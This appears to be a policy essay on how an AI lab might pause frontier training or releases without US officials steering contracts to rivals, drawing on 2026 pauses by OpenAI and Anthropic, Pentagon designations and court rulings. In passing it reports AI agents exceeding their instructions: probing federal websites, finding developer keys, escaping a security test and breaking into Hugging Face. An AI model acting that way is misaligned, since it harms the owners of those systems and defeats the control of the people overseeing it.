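# How an AI lab could pause without losing government support to its rivals

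## What a lab pause is and why officials may turn against it

A lab pause is a decision by an artificial intelligence (AI) company to stop or delay some of its work on frontier models for safety reasons. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability that any lab has reached. Two American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), paused in 2026. Each stopped only some of its work, so the word "pause" means little unless one knows which work stopped.

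US agencies buy frontier models, test them and control their export, so the government has a stake in whether a lab pauses. Some officials, including the president, think of AI as a race with China. An official with that outlook may see a pause as lost ground and withdraw support from the lab. This reaction is a competitiveness backlash. If the official then gives the lab's contracts, network access or other backing to its rivals, that is steering. Steering would cost the pausing lab money, and every other lab would learn that caution loses government business.

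A lab can try to keep officials from turning against a pause in four ways. It can brief security agencies before it announces the pause, have government testers check its evidence, present the halt as protection against foreign adversaries, and continue its defence work. Much of the wider debate about slowing AI is also about practical questions. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for an idealized form of restraint is quite strong, and that the hard questions are whether particular forms are feasible and desirable in practice.

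### What a lab can stop

A frontier model begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs enormous amounts of text and images through it until it can predict and produce such material. This stage alone can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, which drew on a 2024 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A delay in pretraining takes away nothing that an agency already uses, but a security official sees the next generation arriving later, perhaps after a foreign competitor's. The official also has no easy way to check the delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog essay, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the pretraining it postponed in the autumn, and nobody outside will see the work begin.

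Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Developers use RL to turn a model that produces text into an agent that can write software or search a network for weaknesses. Defence and intelligence officials probably care about those skills more than any others. Because a model in RL is close to delivery, a delay of a few weeks will also show up sooner than the same delay in pretraining. But an official responsible for government networks might welcome a pause, because agents with these skills have already strayed onto government systems. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites and in one case had found developer keys at the Department of Education, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI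 pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*.

Labs also use their own models to write code and run experiments for their next models. Stopping this internal use doesn't affect customers and is hard to see from outside, but it may slow progress more than its length suggests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. Its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. An official who measures the race with China in months could easily overlook such a stop.

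A hold on public releases is highly visible, but officials have at times demanded one. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that in June the White House pressed for limits on the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI and drew mounting criticism for it. *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Компьютерное Обозрение and relaying POLITICO, says officials told Anthropic to shut down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a flaw in their safeguards. Amodei refused to withdraw Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign users, and Anthropic took the models off the market. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* suggests a different motive. On either account, security officials wanted the models released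 less widely. A release hold is also the easiest kind of pause to reconcile with government business, since a lab can keep a model from the public and still supply it to chosen agencies.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused in the summer and again later in the year, and most of these pauses stopped more than one kind of work. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, and ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) added that much of the work on Astra, the company's next major model, remained suspended. Anthropic described its summer pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It announced another in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* lists the hold on general release and the delay in pretraining as separate measures, and UNN's *Anthropic took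 a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that full internal use was also postponed.

| Lab | Dates in 2026 | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks in July–August, announced 18 August | RL on its latest models meant for deployment; its largest planned RL run and much Astra work were still on hold at the announcement |
| Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer, reported 31 August | RL in higher-risk environments; outside cyber evaluations |
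| OpenAI | About 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of its most capable models |
| OpenAI | From 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, until January at the earliest; general release of new frontier models; full internal use of one model |

Some of these dates are less certain than they appear. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October after eleven days, which puts the start at 20 September. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times places the decision several days later, just after the company's disclosure about the federal websites. Anthropic's date of 30 November is the date of an essay by Amodei, but techtrenches.dev notes that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already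 mentioned the pretraining delay, so officials could have known about it five weeks earlier. Linking a government action to a pause requires first establishing when the government could have known about the pause.

### The US bodies and what each wants from a lab

The White House sets policy and, in practice, the tone. In September it was hostile to slowing down. Within days of Amodei's call for a slower pace, President Trump cast the push as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Yet the White House had pressed for limits in June, and later in September Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers. The White House probably wants both a visible lead over China and no embarrassing failure, so it could see a pause as a threat to that lead or as a way to avoid such a failure.

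The Commerce Department, which controls exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has more technical needs. After the June dispute, Anthropic sent researchers and security experts to the department to work on fixes and on common criteria for judging a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. So Commerce wants evidence it can assess and people who can explain it. CAISI, which tests frontier models, needs access to them, preferably before release. Its role could grow. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei named it as an agency that might set the capability thresholds above which a lab could not train or deploy a model without better safeguards.

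The Defense Department sees a lab as a supplier. It wants models that will keep running on its networks, on terms it accepts, and it can exclude a supplier it considers a risk. The government acted against Anthropic in February 2026, months before any of the pauses listed above, so those pauses could not have caused that action.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence systems. A model that can find unknown software flaws would help with both jobs, but would be dangerous in the hands of a foreign intelligence service. The NSA therefore has reason to want to know early what a model can do, and to want its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, protected from theft. A pause is more compatible with those interests than with the interests of an office that just needs its software to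 work.

### The backlash argument

The case for turning against a pausing lab has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The pause slows the lab.
2. A slower lab weakens the country against its foreign rival.
3. Officials can get from another lab what the pausing lab no longer supplies.
4. Officials should therefore move their support to that other lab.

A pause almost certainly slows a lab. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. In an October post quoted by techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. How much a pause slows a lab is open to dispute, though. OpenAI's September halt in training lasted eleven days. In August, its smaller training runs and evaluations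 continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the November announcement.

An official who has seen only a headline about halted AI training will probably greatly overestimate how much the pause will set the lab back. The lab can lower that estimate by briefing the agency before the announcement on which work will stop, for how long, and what will continue. But it can't honestly say the pause won't set it back at all. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

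Trump has voiced the second premise. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. He did not announce moving any contracts, so the remarks are evidence of the attitude but not of steering. Amodei shares some of the worry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first, and argues for slowing down instead. He means a general halt, which is much bigger than his own company's delay.

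Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts the leading American labs a few months apart and Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If Anthropic is in front, and each week of delay sets the American frontier back a full week, a six-week pause (about 1.4 months) would use up roughly 12 to 23 per cent of the American lead over China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates, which would make that share smaller.

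Other American labs also limit the damage from one lab's pause. Suppose the leader stops for six months while a domestic rival trails it by three. After three months the rival reaches the point where the leader stopped and continues from there, so the country loses three months in total. The national loss cannot exceed the length of the pause or the leader's margin over the next domestic lab, whichever is shorter. If the lab that pauses was neither leading nor about to lead, the country loses nothing by this measure. This limit no longer applies if all the American labs slow down together, so Trump's objection is stronger against an industry-wide slowdown than against a halt by one company.

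The adversary argument is another objection to the same premise. A lab can also lose its lead through theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anthropic is using part of its six-week pause to guard its weights better. If that works, the pause might protect more of the lead than it uses up, which is plausible but hard to quantify.

Because the American labs are close in capability, a lab that pauses is easier to replace. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports. A unilateral pause leaves other sellers in the market. A lab could fairly reply that the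 second and third premises are in tension, because the country loses little from a pause if a rival can take over within weeks.

That reply probably won't persuade a procurement officer, who may care more about reliability than about the race. OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again, and a buyer who needs a service every day may prefer a supplier that gives no such warning. Continuing defence work during a pause addresses this worry, because a rival has no gap to fill if the agency's service never stops. The agency can still change supplier when the contract comes up for renewal.

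Even if an official accepts all three premises, moving to a rival makes sense only if the danger behind the pause is imaginary or unique to the lab that paused. KTVU lists incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. An agency that left OpenAI for Meta in late August would have moved to a lab whose own model had hacked a company. If government testing by CAISI finds that the hazard is real and present in comparable models, the official has a reason to stay that does not depend on the lab's word. But the lab does not control the result, and if CAISI finds the hazard slight, the official has a better reason to leave than before.

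## What officials can do to a pausing lab, and what has moved them

An official who wants to drop a lab can buy from somebody else. The US government also has harsher measures, and between February and June 2026 it used or threatened nearly all of them against Anthropic. A pause prompted none of these actions, but they give any lab thinking of pausing an idea of how fast officials can act and how much of the damage the courts will undo.

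### The levers

| Lever | Legal basis | Main limit | Use against Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting a contract lapse | Ordinary buying discretion | No retaliation for protected speech | None by itself; the Pentagon went straight to a ban |
| Removal from the federal purchasing schedule | Contract powers of the General Services Administration (GSA) | Agencies may impose only sanctions that the law authorises | Removed from 27 February, restored after 26 March |
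| Supply-chain risk designation, narrow form | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Needs an "adversary"; covers only national security systems | Made 3 March, blocked 26 March, struck down 27 August |
| Supply-chain risk designation, broad form | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Notice and 30 days to reply, unless the matter is urgent | Made 3 March, upheld 25 September |
| Export controls | Usually the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Restrict foreign access, not domestic sales | 12 to 30 June |
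| Compulsion | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Must serve national defence | Threatened 24 February, never used |

Letting a contract lapse is the mildest of these and the hardest to challenge, since the agency needs no finding of risk. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own lawyer acknowledged to the appeals judges that the government can just not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) otherwise went badly for the government, but it leaves the Defense Department free to choose its AI supplier. A lab that loses a renewal after a pause would probably have to prove that officials were punishing it for its speech, which is hard to do if those officials were careful to leave little evidence.

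The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of the rest of the government. It runs the multiple award schedule, a set of long-term contracts with commercial firms, and USAi.gov, a site that offers AI models to agencies. A lab that GSA removes from both loses its easiest route to civilian agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing from Congress's nonpartisan research office, records that GSA removed Anthropic from both and restored it after a judge intervened in March. The California court found that GSA and seven other civilian agencies had violated 5 U.S.C. 558, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority, by carrying out an unlawful presidential order. If GSA had cited an ordinary contractual reason, the removal would have been much harder to overturn.

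The two supply-chain statutes are similar, but a few differences in wording turned out to matter a great deal. Under *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* (section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code), the risk must be that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The defence secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell the relevant congressional committees which alternatives the department considered. The secretary can also prevent bid protests and court review by formally restricting disclosure of the reasons.

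Section 4713 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, is broader. The head of any executive agency can use it, for nearly all information technology, against the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The agency must ordinarily give the supplier notice and 30 days to reply before excluding it. If the agency head declares an urgent national security interest, the agency can exclude the supplier first and notify it afterwards. The agency must review each exclusion every year, and the power expires at the end of 2033. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the supplier has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Officials had rarely used either statute before, and Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, found only one publicly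 reported use, in September 2025.

Export controls usually keep technology from foreign rivals, but they can also take a product off the domestic market. The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covered foreign nationals inside the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic presumably could not sort its users by nationality, which would explain why it withdrew the models from everyone. Blocking sales would not help an official who thinks a pause is slowing the country down, so export controls are a greater threat to a lab that releases too much than to one that releases too little.

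The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders for national defence. At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, warned Anthropic that his department might declare the company essential to national security and use the act to compel it to supply its models without restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government has not disputed it.

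Officials can use the other levers to punish a lab, but compulsion could end the pause. The risk to a lab would depend on what it has stopped. Officials could demand a finished model that a lab is holding back, but a lab that has postponed pretraining has no product to hand over. It is doubtful that the Act would let officials order a company to train a model it considers unsafe. No court has ruled on either situation.

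### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business

Anthropic entered the dispute as an established supplier. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude was the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model. The company had a Top Secret facility clearance, which had taken 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreements with the same ceiling. Anthropic's terms for military users already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

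In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that AI made possible kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The research service, relying on press reports, traces the demand to Anthropic's questions about the use of Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But according to the court record, the demand began months before the raid, so the raid may have worsened the dispute but can't have started it.

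At the February meeting Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

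Agencies complied before any formal finding existed. GSA suspended Claude and the Office of Personnel Management blocked it the same day. On the Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it, and the Treasury followed on Monday. Hegseth signed the formal designations only on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

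The Pentagon quickly steered the business to Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. By 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, but not from Anthropic.

The rest of the government was less consistent. In April Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, and on the 17th Amodei held talks at the White House that the company called productive. Some agencies, reportedly including the NSA, began using the model while the Pentagon was still removing Claude. The export controls came in June, and Commerce lifted them after 18 days. In September Michael, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic and that the rest would go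 by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

### What the courts decided, and why they disagreed

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, because challenges to the two designations go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the narrow designation and the president's order on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the broad one but agreed that the case needed a speedy decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

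The California injunction stayed in force after the Washington order, and Lin noted in her later ruling that the government had been complying with it for more than five months. The research service's April briefing is wrong to say that the Washington order undid it. In practice, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude in work that was not for the Pentagon, as MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, explained at the time.

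Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public speech, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with the company. Much of the Pentagon's technical case had failed by then. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems.

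On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's function by training it to decline certain tasks, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since only the statute she applied requires a bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) records that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October and that the request was still pending in November.

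The courts could reconcile their readings of the statutes, but they disagreed about what had caused the exclusion. Lin concluded that it was the publicity. She noted that the two usage limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Anthropic and cleared it for secret work. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the cause was Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term, because the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it and the Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei had published on the subject.

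Both courts argue that officials can't have been provoked by something they had long tolerated. But two things changed in quick succession. The Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused in public. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier. It does not explain why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every defence contractor, or why he announced this on social media before his department had done the paperwork. The publicity explains those actions better. Michael's memorandum says that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

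The passages Lin quotes from the memorandum include no complaint that Anthropic was developing models too slowly. But the D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute could still apply to some pauses. The National Law Review's analysis points out that a software company able to cut off a customer for non-payment might count as a supply-chain risk, because it could "deny" the government access. A lab that can suspend a hosted model for safety reasons is in much the same position. A second National Law Review article, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, concludes that officials might now use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with operational needs. A halt in training should be safer for the lab, because it doesn't change a model the agency already has. This is an extrapolation from the ruling, which the full court may yet narrow.

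### Would a pause alone be enough?

Usage limits may trigger steering while pauses do not. The main evidence is the comparison with OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had Pentagon agreements with the same ceiling. OpenAI reached terms in February and Anthropic did not. OpenAI then paused some training in the summer and again in September, without any publicly known designation or ban. The Congressional Research Service briefing, updated on 14 October, after both pauses, mentions OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon but no government action against the company. The briefing is about Anthropic, though, so this omission is weak evidence that there was none.

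The history of Mythos gives a little more support. Anthropic was already withholding the model in February but announced it only in April. When officials learned what the company had and how narrowly it meant to release it, several wanted to cooperate. Holding back a release coincided with better relations, but Anthropic was also offering agencies access at the time, which alone could explain the warmth.

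The June export controls fit the inference less well. Officials wanted fewer restrictions on Claude in February but more in June, when they asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5. Both times, the company turned down a direct request from the government. If that is what moves officials, usage limits are only one example, and a pause becomes dangerous when it withholds something an official has specifically asked for. A lab that postpones pretraining a model no agency has ordered isn't refusing a request, but a lab that stops work on a system it has promised to the Pentagon is. Two episodes involving one company can't establish this, and some officials may just dislike Anthropic.

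Several other differences could explain why OpenAI kept its business:

- Its pauses were short. An agency that uses existing models might not notice an eleven-day halt in training at all.
- The companies' political standing differed. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company. Amodei wrote in a leaked memo to staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump, but he was an interested party and wrote it on the day of the ban.
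- OpenAI had its Pentagon deal before it paused. An official would have had to undo something that already worked, which takes more effort than declining to sign in the first place.
- Anthropic had little Pentagon business left to lose by the time it disclosed its own summer pause. Its later pauses therefore reveal almost nothing about how the department treats a supplier in good standing that stops work.
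- Officials can steer work away quietly. If a program office gave its next order to Google because OpenAI seemed unreliable, there might never be a public trace.

There is no sign that Anthropic's summer pause hurried the Pentagon's move away from the company. The removal order of 5 March allowed 180 days, which ran out on 1 September, and Anthropic disclosed its pause on 31 August. On 10 September the removal was running late. The Pentagon still had about a tenth of the classified workload to move and expected to need until the end of the month. But because the department was already leaving, a dramatic response to the pause was unlikely anyway.

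In 2026, short, partial pauses did not lead to a visible ban, but a public refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms did. How officials would treat a long pause by a lab they depend on remains untested.

### What officials said

Officials' words were harsher than their actions. When OpenAI halted training in September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", the Los Angeles Times reported. He considers fears about AI overblown. But he also suggested he planned no crackdown on the companies, and a president who doesn't want to regulate labs may be content to let them pause voluntarily.

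The agencies whose websites OpenAI's agents had probed were even calmer. A Securities and Exchange Commission spokesman said the agents had obtained no non-public information, and the Department of Education said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. The agencies commented only on the incidents, not on the pause, but their officials had a direct grievance against OpenAI and chose to play it down.

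Michael's remarks on 10 September are the clearest sign of how the Pentagon's leadership thinks about slowing down. He was answering a former Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Michael dismissed the warning as "fear of data centers, fear of change" in one well-written tweet, according to Constantin. He said the Pentagon needed software for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way", and suggested that the market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms. A lab that told him it was pausing because of catastrophic risk would get little sympathy. However, he was talking about a prediction and about restrictions on use. An official could easily scoff at those and still accept a supplier stopping a training run for a few weeks to fix a specific security failure.

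### What a lab stands to lose

Losing the Pentagon as a customer directly cost Anthropic little revenue. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year. On 12 February the company put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion, so the agreement could bring in no more than about 0.7 per cent of annual revenue. By May the run rate had passed $47 billion and the share had fallen to about 0.2 per cent. The true share was probably lower, since the department did not have to spend the full $200 million.

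Even the short-lived export controls may have cost Anthropic more than the whole Pentagon agreement was worth. At the May run rate, the company's total revenue over the 18 days would have been about $2.3 billion. Its losses in June exceeded the value of the agreement if the two blocked models would have brought in more than about 9 per cent of that revenue and customers did not switch to older versions of Claude. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so the losses may well have been smaller than that, but the comparison shows how small the agreement was relative to Anthropic's revenue.

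Anthropic could lose much more revenue from contractors than from its direct agreement with the Pentagon. A defence contractor that builds Claude into its own products pays Anthropic whether or not that agreement exists, and will drop Claude if its government customers object. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion, the lowest reading of that phrase, is ten times the agreement's ceiling and about 4 per cent of the May run rate. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate because it was seeking an injunction, and its estimate was based on the sweeping ban that Lin later struck down, but the government offered nothing to rebut it.

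The damage also spreads further than the legal order requires. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. The designation that survived in court applies only to the performance of defence contracts, but it is unclear what that covers. The National Law Review notes that a contractor might run its accounts or personnel records on software that contains Claude, and that some may find it easier to drop Anthropic's products altogether. A pausing lab would face the same problem if officials hinted that it was unreliable, even without a formal finding.

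Access to government networks takes a long time to win back. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it for operations. While a lab is locked out, staff get used to the replacement and contractors build their tools around it. If a lab paused for six weeks and had to start again from the beginning, it would be out of the classified market for about 18 months. It would also lose the regular contact with security officials that might have helped it explain the next pause.

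Evidence on investors is mixed. Anthropic said some of its investors had raised concerns. A group of former defence officials, academics and technology-policy leaders warned Congress that serious investors could not build around a market in which the government blacklists American firms. Yet Anthropic's run rate more than tripled between February and May, and the D.C. Circuit noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. The dispute even seems to have won it some customers, as Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban.

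A pausing lab should not count on having Anthropic's luck. Anthropic was growing very fast and had new models to sell, and an injunction protected it from the worst of the measures for most of the period. A lab in a long pause would have less to sell just when its investors were asking whether the government had turned against it. Courts can help, but not immediately. Anthropic waited 27 days for its injunction and six months for a final ruling on the narrow designation, and contractors were already looking for replacements in the first month.

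## Briefing security agencies before the announcement

An official who first hears of a pause from a reporter has to respond at once, and a hostile first remark is awkward to take back. A lab can avoid this by briefing officials before it announces the pause. OpenAI notified the Trump administration of at least one part of its summer pause. A few weeks later it notified the Australian government of a security breach, but did so badly. The two cases give some idea of what early notice can do, though they are not a controlled comparison.

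### Whom to tell, when, and what to hand over

No federal law sets out how to announce a pause, so a lab has to devise its own procedure. If the pause affects a service that the Pentagon or the NSA uses, the office that manages the contract should hear first, because it may need to make other arrangements. The lab can then brief technical staff at CAISI and in the office of the National Cyber Director, the president's cybersecurity adviser, so that they can judge whether the danger is real. The White House chief of staff and the commerce secretary should hear within hours of the technical staff, because reporters will ask them both about China. Congress can come last, shortly before the announcement, because each committee adds many people who might leak the news.

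How much notice the lab should give depends on the danger. If a model is already breaking into other people's systems, the lab should stop it first and phone officials the same day. For a planned measure, such as postponing pretraining, two or three working days' notice is probably about right. That gives an agency time to check how far it depends on the lab without giving opponents time to organise. A contract office that will lose a service may need weeks, but the lab can warn it about that loss without revealing the whole plan.

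The lab should leave a short written paper behind, because officials will pass the news on to colleagues who were not in the room. It needs to cover:

- **The trigger.** What the lab found, how sure it is, and whether other labs' models probably have the same problem.
- **The scope.** Which models and which stages of work stop, and from what date.
- **What continues.** Existing contracts, technical support, security fixes and any testing with the government.
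- **The conditions for resuming.** The safeguards or test results the lab is waiting for, and the date on which it will next report.

The last item is the hardest to write because an official worried about China will want an end date, but a lab that promises one may have to choose between resuming before it is ready and breaking its word. Anthropic found a reasonable compromise in November. It said it would extend its six-week delay in pretraining if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That gave officials a date to expect news without committing the company to resume then.

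Throughout the briefings, the lab should tell officials that it has decided to pause, not ask for their approval. An official who approves a pause shares the blame if a Chinese lab then catches up and gets little credit for an accident that never happens, so the safe answer is "not yet". Asking also suggests that the government has a say in whether a private company trains a model, which in general it doesn't. The lab can still take advice on what officials know better, such as which agencies depend on a product or which technical details would help an attacker. It helps to have a record showing that the company's leadership made the decision before the first meeting.

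### What OpenAI told Washington before August

OpenAI planned Altman's July trip to Washington as a preview of its next models. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters on 21 July that Altman would discuss the models and their effect on work (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models*, 2026). Before Altman arrived, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code.

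Altman met senators on 29 July and told reporters that the hack came up "a little bit" (The American Bazaar, *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident*, 2026). His schedule for the next day included White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, presidential technology adviser Michael Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The stated subjects were upcoming models and voluntary government testing (Rozen, *OpenAI's Sam Altman to discuss AI safety tests with White House officials*). Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None of these people runs an intelligence agency or a military program. OpenAI may have briefed the NSA and the Pentagon privately, but the known meetings were mostly political.

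On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. In the company's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous models, "critical" means that a model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced the finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and promised to test the model with government agencies.

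The company gave the news to Axios first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", so the administration knew by the time the article appeared. It could have known the final conclusion for at most a few hours before the announcement, but the evaluations had been suggesting that conclusion for several days, and OpenAI may have warned officials that a delay was likely.

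The official's statement covers only the release of Astra, the part of the pause that officials should find easiest to accept. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, but did not announce this until 18 August. It had stopped some other research immediately after the incident, so part of the pause was already in force when Altman was due to meet Wiles. He had a good opportunity to explain it to her, 19 days before the public found out. Neither side has said whether he did.

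### What the August pause covered

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the 18 August announcement, describes the scope in fair detail, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) updates that description to 1 September.

| Work | Position on 18 August | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research with code execution or internet tools | Stopped straight after the Hugging Face incident; some of it running again under new controls | OpenAI was clearing the rest one workload at a time |
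| RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Two-week halt | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| The largest planned frontier RL run | On hold | Restarted on 28 August |
| Astra training and evaluation | Continuing where it met the new security requirements; many workloads still stopped | Some smaller experimental runs still on hold on 1 September |
| Smaller training runs and evaluations | Continuing | Used to test the safeguards |
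| Customer products and other research | Continuing | No announced interruption |

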